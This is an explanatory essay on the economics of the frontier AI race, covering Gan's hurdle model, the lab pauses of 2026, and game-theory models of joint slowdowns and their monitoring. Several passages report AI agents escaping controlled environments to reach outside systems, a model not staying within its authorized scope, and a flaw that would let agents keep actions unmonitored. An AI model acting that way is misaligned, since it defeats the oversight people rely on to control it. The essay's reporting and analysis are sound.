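Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, adds dates and probabilities in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, uses another 5% for safety research, and serves customers with the rest. Computing power doubles every six months, and research speeds up as AI improves. A lab that puts half of its computing power into capability research finishes in 18 months and makes half of its progress in the last three.

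The danger comes partly from using a capable model and partly from training a stronger one. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds. A lab that slows down reaches each stage better prepared but spends longer exposed to the models it already has. Gan defines the "value of a month" as the net reduction in hazard from one more month of delay. A value of 1% makes the labs about 1% more likely to survive, which raises their expected earnings by the same proportion.

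In one model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a base value and one also wins a prize. Arriving early helps a lab win but doesn't guarantee it. For a lab with two otherwise equal rivals, a four-month head start raises its chance of winning from 33% to 40%, and a one-year head start raises it to 55%.

A lab accepts another month of delay if the value of that month is greater than:

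*Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*

*N* is the number of labs, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, the cost of receiving money a month later. The sensitivity *k* measures how much the chance of winning depends on arrival dates, and *p* is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan calls the result the hurdle.

A case with three labs shows where the formula comes from. Each lab has a base value of $100 billion, and the prize is $300 billion, half of the industry's $600 billion, so *p* is 0.5. Each lab expects $200 billion if there is no catastrophe. If one lab delays by a month, it loses $0.5 billion to discounting, with *r* at 0.25%. Its chance of winning also falls by about 1.7 percentage points, with *k* at 7.5%, which costs it another $5 billion. In total it loses $5.5 billion, or 2.75% of the $200 billion it expects.

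The delay makes only that lab's own project safer, and its project accounts for a third of the industry's hazard. A month that reduces the whole hazard by 2.75% when everyone waits would reduce it by less than 1% when one lab waits alone. For the lab to break even, the value of a month has to be three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. The formula gives the same answer:

3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

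If a common rule delays all three labs by a month, each lab's chance of winning stays the same and all three projects become safer. The only loss is from discounting, so another month of delay is justified as long as it is worth more than 0.25%, compared with 8.3% for racing labs. Each further month is worth less than the one before, so a common rule delays the labs for longer than they would choose while racing.

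| Scenario | Hurdle | Share of computing power for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Five racing labs | 12.5% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, speed earns no prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
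| Three labs, common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Under the common rule, labs do almost no research at first. They still finish in under six years because computing power grows nearly 3,000-fold in 69 months, so even a tiny share of it eventually amounts to a lot of computing power. If the rule is allowed to delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the takeoff lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

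Racing labs depart from the common rule because they compete for the prize and because each ignores some of the risk it imposes on the others, which is the hazard externality. Gan removes these two forces one at a time. Without the contest, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%. If the contest continues but each lab counts all the hazard its own research adds, the chance falls to 33%. Each change has a large effect because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times as much safety benefit to offset any loss in its chance of winning.

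### Does a fifth lab speed up the race?

In the table, the takeoff gets shorter as the number of labs grows, until the labs have no computing power left to move into research. With more labs, each one races harder because it takes into account a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals to take the prize from.

The first reason depends on an assumption about risk. In Gan's main version, the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same however many labs there are, so a newcomer takes over part of it. In an alternative version, each new project adds as much danger as each existing one. The hurdle is then highest with three labs, at 8.3%, and drops to 7.5% with five. A fourth and fifth lab would therefore slow the takeoff slightly, but the total risk would still rise because five dangerous projects would be running instead of three.

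The effect of adding a rival also depends on where its computers come from. Gan assumes that each new lab brings its own, whereas *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* divides a fixed supply among more firms. Labs compete for the same chips today, but the supply is growing, so the real situation is probably between these two assumptions.

### What happens when the prize shrinks

Gan tests a smaller prize by lowering its share of industry value from 50% to 25% and leaving the other inputs alone. The hurdle falls to 4.5%:

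3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.25 = 4.5%

Labs then put about 8% of their computing power into research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. Halving *k* gives the same hurdle, and Gan reports a takeoff of 29.4 months in that case. A smaller prize therefore slows the takeoff by nearly a year in this model, though it is still much faster than under a common rule.

The prize must fall by more than half for its share to halve. If each lab's base value stays at $100 billion, the prize has to fall by two-thirds, from $300 billion to $100 billion. The hurdle depends on the prize relative to the base value, so the effect of competition depends heavily on which of them it reduces. The next table applies the formula to four cases with three labs.

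| | Base value of each lab | Prize | Each lab expects | Hurdle | Takeoff period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 billion | $300 billion | $200 billion | 8.3% | 18 months |
| Only the prize falls | $100 billion | $100 billion | $133 billion | 4.5% | 29 months |
| Both fall by half | $50 billion | $150 billion | $100 billion | 8.3% | 18 months |
| Only the base value falls | $50 billion | $300 billion | $150 billion | 10.8% | 15 months |

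Labs expect the lowest returns in the third case, yet they develop just as fast as they did at the start. A price war that cuts every lab's returns in proportion has no effect on the pace, and one that mainly hurts the losers speeds it up. Only the second case supports the hope that poor returns will slow the race.

The third row probably understates the effect of lower returns, because the labs in Gan's model double their computing power every six months regardless of what they earn. In the Tullock contest, halving the prize halves what labs spend. If lower returns made labs buy fewer computers, the takeoff would last longer than the table shows.

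Gan's labs lose nothing except the missed prize when a rival wins, and adding a further loss would offset the effect of a smaller prize. In the second row, a winner ends up with $200 billion and a loser with $100 billion. If each loser also lost $50 billion of its existing value, for instance because customers left, it would have only $50 billion. The difference between winning and losing would rise to $150 billion, and the hurdle would return to 8.3%. In this example, a $50 billion loss is enough to cancel the effect of a $200 billion cut in the prize.

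The model also leaves out the revenue that labs earn from customers during the takeoff. This revenue could lead labs to do less research, because computing power that serves customers brings in money immediately. But it could also lead them to do more, because customers may leave a lab whose model falls behind. Anthropic's dependence on its newest models suggests that the second effect could be strong.

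### If labs published everything

According to Gan, publishing every capability finding immediately would slow the labs as much as a common rule, because they would all work from one shared frontier. Extra research by one lab would bring the end of the takeoff forward by the same amount for its rivals, so the lab could not improve its chance of winning. The research would save everyone a little time and add a matching amount of danger, and the lab would make the same trade-off between them as under a common rule. The hurdle would be 0.25%, and the takeoff would last 69 months.

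Open-weight models fall far short of this because they usually arrive months after the best closed models, often without all the research behind them. Gan accepts that a delay before publication brings back part of the contest and that labs could keep their best findings private. Foreign rivals, which the model omits, could use published findings too.

Like slow imitation, a short delay could even speed up the race by giving the leader a brief advantage that it has to keep renewing.

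### One cautious lab

A lab that slows down alone achieves about a quarter of what it would if every lab slowed down by the same amount. In the table, one of three labs cuts the share of its computing power that it uses for research, and the other two choose their best response. Without any restraint, all three use 50% of their computing power for research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

| Cautious lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | If all three labs did the same |
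|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The two rivals slow down, which partly agrees with the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors. In that model, competitors respond to a credible commitment to caution by slowing down too, and UChicago Harris reports that this can leave every firm better off. Gan's result is less encouraging because it depends on the prize.

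When one lab slows down a little, its rivals' chances of winning improve. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which encourages caution. But each is also closer to an even chance of winning, where a little extra speed makes the most difference. With three labs, the incentive for caution is stronger only if the prize is more than three times a lab's base value. At Gan's starting point, the prize is exactly three times that value, so the rivals react only to a large slowdown.

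A smaller prize could therefore make it harder for one lab to slow its rivals by slowing down itself. If the prize falls to the size of a lab's base value, as in the 29-month case, the whole race is slower, but rivals speed up when one lab slows down slightly.

### The verdict on the White House accord

Gan applies the model to the voluntary accord on safety controls that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so each lab gains as much from going faster as before, and the hurdle stays at 8.3%. A voluntary pledge to go slower would fail in the model, because each lab would profit by breaking it.

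Audits might persuade labs to do more safety research, but the labs would give up part of the added safety by going faster. If all three labs raised safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, they would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if they made the same safety effort under a common rule on speed. Making safety research more productive has a similar result. In Gan's examples, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit. The model does not include auditors, so it can't be used to judge whether the accord's audits would work.

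### The assumptions that decide the answer

Gan takes the 18-month takeoff, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the three labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumes that racing labs put 50% of their computing power into research and chooses *k* to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a speed, given the assumed danger. It cannot be evidence that real labs race this fast or that they race for a prize. Gan also assumes that the prize's share is 50%, and a larger share with a smaller *k* would fit equally well.

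Delay is useful only if safety research makes progress in the meantime. Without that progress, waiting would expose everyone to dangerous models for longer, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down. The common rule also serves the labs' interests and leaves out what other people would lose in a catastrophe and what customers would lose by waiting for better AI.

The labs in Gan's model also choose a research share at the start and keep it, so they cannot react when a rival pulls ahead or punish one that breaks an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms change speed at any time, so they can pause together.

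The effect of a smaller prize depends most on how dangerous the race is assumed to be. At a 75% chance of catastrophe, a month of delay is so valuable that only a strong contest could make labs refuse it, and weakening the contest has a large effect. When Gan fits the model to a 25% chance, the hurdle is only 1.7%, and discounting and the hazard externality make up nearly half of it. Halving the prize's share would lower that hurdle by about 28%, compared with 45% in the more dangerous case.

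If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, labs would put more than half of their computing power into research even if speed earned them no prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of that chance are 5% to 10%. These estimates are probably too low here because they don't assume a full-speed race, which should be more dangerous. But a lab leader who believed them would have little reason to slow down if the prize shrank.

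## The pauses of 2026: slowing alone and slowing together

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their training in 2026. The pauses were short and partial, but they provide some real evidence to compare with the theoretical models. Both companies had also made their safety promises depend partly on what their rivals did.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change came in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift in Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic also warned that some future safeguards may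 be impossible without collective action across the industry.

If every lab will pause only when it is well ahead, at most one lab would have to pause at any time. In practice, perhaps none would, because a lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index typically lasts about seven weeks.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contains a different escape clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. But if every lab had such a clause, one careless release could lower standards everywhere, much as players in the racing experiment copied each other's unsafe choices. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules.

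The essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that investors made Anthropic's old promise impossible to keep. It cites a calculation by the data company PitchBook that Anthropic's valuation made sense only if revenue reached $345–450 billion in 2030, which would be hard to achieve if Anthropic stopped while competitors carried on. That is a good reason to expect labs to avoid long pauses, but short ones are still possible, since Anthropic delayed a major stage of training soon after its shares began trading.

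### The pauses from August to December

The August and September pauses followed incidents in which AI agents at both companies got out of controlled environments and reached external computer systems without permission.

| Company | Made public | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18 August | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
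| Anthropic | 31 August | Riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | By 25 September | Training its most capable models and running them with tools | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI | 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Anthropic | 30 November | Pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks |

In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, the model learns from huge amounts of data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, it practises tasks and learns from its successes. The August dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI also moved resources to safety. Siegler thought at the time that the whole frontier looked "sort of paused", though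 there was no formal agreement (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, 2026).

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them escape onto the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

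UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the next generation of models to meet a higher standard of safety before training began. He said no incident had caused the company's November delay. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. He acknowledged that smaller research projects continued and would make up for part of the lost time.

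Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that many employees at both companies thought their most powerful internal models were too dangerous to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones entirely.

### What did slowing cost?

There is little sign that OpenAI lost customers because of the August and September pauses, since its revenue run rate grew by about 70% between early July and September. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply over the same months, but its pause is only one of many possible reasons. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both cut prices during the quarter. Mowshowitz mentions problems with how Anthropic's Fable model retains customers' data, and claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter anyway.

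A pause in training should not affect sales straight away, because customers are buying models the lab has already finished. The loss comes months later, if the next model arrives late. The same delay makes rankings hard to interpret. On 7 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 were tied for first place on the index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was ahead by the end of the month, but OpenAI would have lost first place even without its pause, because Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to the pause.

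OpenAI also lowered its fundraising target in October, from $30 billion to about $20 billion, and the valuation it wanted from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). The valuation target fell by 11%, but the Nasdaq 100 had fallen by about 10% from its peak, so the cut doesn't necessarily mean that investors were worried about the pauses.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably the most expensive decision, since it kept a new product from customers. Sales for the rest of 2026 may be lower as a result, but competition from Meta's Muse Wonder and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both announced that autumn, will also affect them.

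A good measurement would compare a lab that paused with a similar lab that did not. OpenAI and Anthropic paused within weeks of each other, so their relative positions could stay the same even if both slowed down. Anthropic's November delay may be a better test. If its next model comes out six weeks late and competitors keep to their schedules, Anthropic could miss an entire period in the lead, because a typical lead lasts only slightly longer than that.

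### Calls to slow down together

In January 2026 Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Fudenberg and Koh quote Amodei as adding that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In June Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and researcher Marina Favaro argued the world should have the option of slowing down. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* reports that they thought a slowdown would need agreement from all frontier labs and support from governments.

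In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to slow automated AI research if necessary, but it does not call for an immediate slowdown.

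In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside the labs, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest labs endorsed slower development. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) notes that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

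On 29 September six AI and chip companies signed the White House accord, promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race.

Anthropic's prospectus in October was more cautious than the essay. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, the company will accept embedded evaluators but will not limit the pace of frontier development unless the whole industry does. The November delay went slightly beyond that position.

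In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for rules that bind every lab. Labs would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and the government could block training or releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists among the essay's principles a "speed limit" meant to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, so it could use at most four to six successive models this way each year, however fast AI research became. The rule would also slow current work a little, because researchers would have to use models that were two or three months old.

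On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Labs would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. By early December the calls had produced no new law.

### Objections to a joint slowdown

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to control. Large labs can afford fixed costs that small ones cannot. If the rules cost $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, but nearly half of the Chinese developer Zhipu's 2025 revenue. Congress could exempt small developers, but safety advocates say small models can be dangerous too, especially when people can download and change them. A rule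 based on what a model can do would address both concerns better than one based on company size.

Large labs may also profit from slowing down together, as disk-drive makers did from a limit on entry in Igami's simulation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established firms' profits. The timing of Anthropic's appeals adds to the suspicion, because the company published one in the week it confidentially filed to sell shares and another 11 days after the shares started trading. But a rule that raises labs' profits can also make the public safer. The labs' self-interest is a reason to examine the proposals closely, particularly who may enter the market and who pays for the checks.

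Critics also say that a slowdown would help China. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited the $53 billion that Alibaba plans to invest as it works toward superintelligence. A six-week pause by every American lab would use up about a third of their four-month lead over open models, many of which are Chinese, but it would also leave some Chinese developers with less to copy. A one-year pause without China would last three times as long as that lead. Shengjia Zhao wrote in a comment on the employees' letter that pacing can work only if countries do it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

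Antitrust law could stop the companies from arranging a slowdown themselves. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. An agreement between labs to delay better models could look similar. Each lab can still pause on its own, and companies can lawfully campaign together for legislation. If Congress sets the pace, the labs don't need a private agreement, which is another point in favour of Amodei's second essay.

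### When a firm stops only if its rival stops

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models this problem with two firms that develop technology at the same steady speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits grows as the more advanced of the two technologies improves. Once both firms have stopped, the danger ends and they go on earning from what they have built.

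Each firm compares how fast further development would raise its profits with the yearly rate of disaster. As long as the profit growth rate is higher, the firm continues whatever its rival does. Once the rate of disaster is higher, the firm would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too, because otherwise it would lose customers and still face the danger.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the two rates are equal. A firm at that point can safely stop first because it knows its rival will see it stop and then want to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh also find that neither firm stops before the point where it would stop if its rival had never made any progress.

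In one example, the latest stopping point is:

(1/*κ*) × ln((*β* + *γ*/2) / *λ*)

Here *β* is the yearly growth in the value of a firm's own technology, and *γ* is how strongly a lead affects market share. The rate of disaster starts at *λ* and grows at rate *κ*. The table uses the paper's values of 0.3 for *β*, 0.2 for *λ* and 0.4 for *κ*.

| *γ* | Market share of a firm one year ahead | Latest stopping point | Chance of disaster by then |
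|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 years | 22% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 2.5 years | 58% |
| 1 | 73% | 3.5 years | 78% |

These values are illustrative, but the formula helps show whether poor returns would slow the race. It does not include the overall size of the market, so, as in Gan's model, a price war that halves both firms' profits has no effect on when they stop, whereas making a lead less valuable has a large effect.

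### How quickly rivals must learn of a stop

Real labs cannot immediately see that a competitor has stopped training, so Fudenberg and Koh add a random delay to their model. They work through an example with a 63% chance of disaster in each year that development continues. Each firm expects future profits worth ten years of its current profit if both stop right away, but only 1.2 years' worth if they race forever.

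A firm that stops first expects 9.1 years' worth if its rival takes a month on average to notice, and 4.7 if the rival takes a year. If the average delay is longer than 15 years, stopping first is worse than racing, and both firms may continue until a disaster happens.

Each firm would rather be the second to stop. If news of a stop takes a year on average to reach the other firm, that firm can keep developing until it finds out, and it then expects 6.9 years' worth of profit instead of 4.7. Both firms may therefore hold out for a while. They gain less by holding out when news travels faster, and if it travels fast enough, they go only slightly past the point where they would have stopped with perfect information.

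### Three levels of trust

A lab may also suspect that its competitor will never stop, perhaps because its leaders don't believe in the danger. In the same example, with an average delay of two years, the result depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is willing to stop.

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms always race until disaster |
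| 9–17% | They may stop together or race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Endless racing becomes less likely as trust grows |

At the middle level, firms will stop on an agreed date if each expects the other to stop, but neither will stop first. At the highest level, a firm gains by stopping first unless its rival is already likely to stop. If each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is willing to stop, two firms that are both willing will race forever at most 4% of the time.

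Little trust is needed in this example because racing is almost suicidal. If the yearly chance of disaster is 45% instead of 63%, the formulas imply that both firms race until disaster unless each thinks the other is at least 38% likely to stop. Labs that disagree about the danger, or think it is small, would need far more trust.

Better monitoring can make cooperation harder at first. With trust at about 8%, the firms can agree on a date to stop if news that the other has stopped takes more than 2.3 years to arrive. If the news arrives faster, each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and the agreement fails. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about seven months.

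The pauses of 2026 were temporary, but firms in this model can never restart once they stop. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms that can pause and resume while safety research catches up. These firms always race if the danger is low and can keep to a safe pace if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible. Stopping may also not remove the danger if existing AI models remain hazardous. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms then respond to how fast the danger is growing, and that a high but constant risk cannot stop the race.

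### The argument that a moratorium serves self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about governments. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. If no catastrophe occurs, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 minus the winner's advantage. A catastrophe harms both states by an amount that can be many times the value of winning.

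The next table applies their formulas to two equally capable states that are fairly sure what superintelligence requires.

| Winner's advantage | Both race if a catastrophe costs | A joint pause needs trust if it costs | Each pauses regardless if it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 1.6 | 1.6–8.9 | More than 8.9 |
| 0.7 | Less than 0.8 | 0.8–5.9 | More than 5.9 |
| 0.3 | Never | 0–2.0 | More than 2.0 |

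A smaller prize makes a pause much easier in this model. In the middle column, as in *Racing to Ruin*, each side would stop if it expected the other to stop. When one state is well ahead, another possible outcome is that it pauses while the other races to catch up.

The argument is weaker for companies. A state could lose its population in a catastrophe, while a company's owners, as shareholders, can lose only what they invested. The owners and staff would also suffer personally, but they may believe that stopping their own company would barely change the danger.

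Roussel and colleagues also make the pause look more attractive than a real moratorium might be. In their equations, when both states pause, one of them still wins, with no risk. The model therefore describes a slower, perfectly safe race and leaves out the cost of going years without superintelligence. It has only two players, who choose once. Their evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI comes mostly from 2023 and 2024. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. It does show that a state acting only in its own interest would not always choose to race.

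### What rivals would have to see

For a joint slowdown to last, labs would need to know whether their competitors had stopped large training runs and whether they had started again. OpenAI's September pause shows how far they are from knowing this. The company resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The 22-day delay was twice as long as the pause itself.

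Release dates reveal little about the pace of development, because a lab can delay releasing a model while still using it for research. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the longer a lab can hide its internal capabilities, the larger the lead it can build before its competitor reacts, and the harder it is to keep to a safe pace. A promise to slow down would therefore have to cover unreleased models too.

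Embedded evaluators could help if they are allowed to tell other labs promptly whether a run has stopped, without revealing how it works. If they report only to the lab they inspect, its competitors gain little reassurance. They would also need good access. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

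Large training runs should be the easiest to check, because they occupy huge numbers of computers for weeks. The cloud companies renting out those computers could confirm when they are idle or doing other work. Small experiments are much harder to detect, and Amodei admits they can make up for part of a pause. His 60- to 90-day wait would need the closest inspection, since only someone inside a lab can tell when its researchers first use a new model to build the next one.
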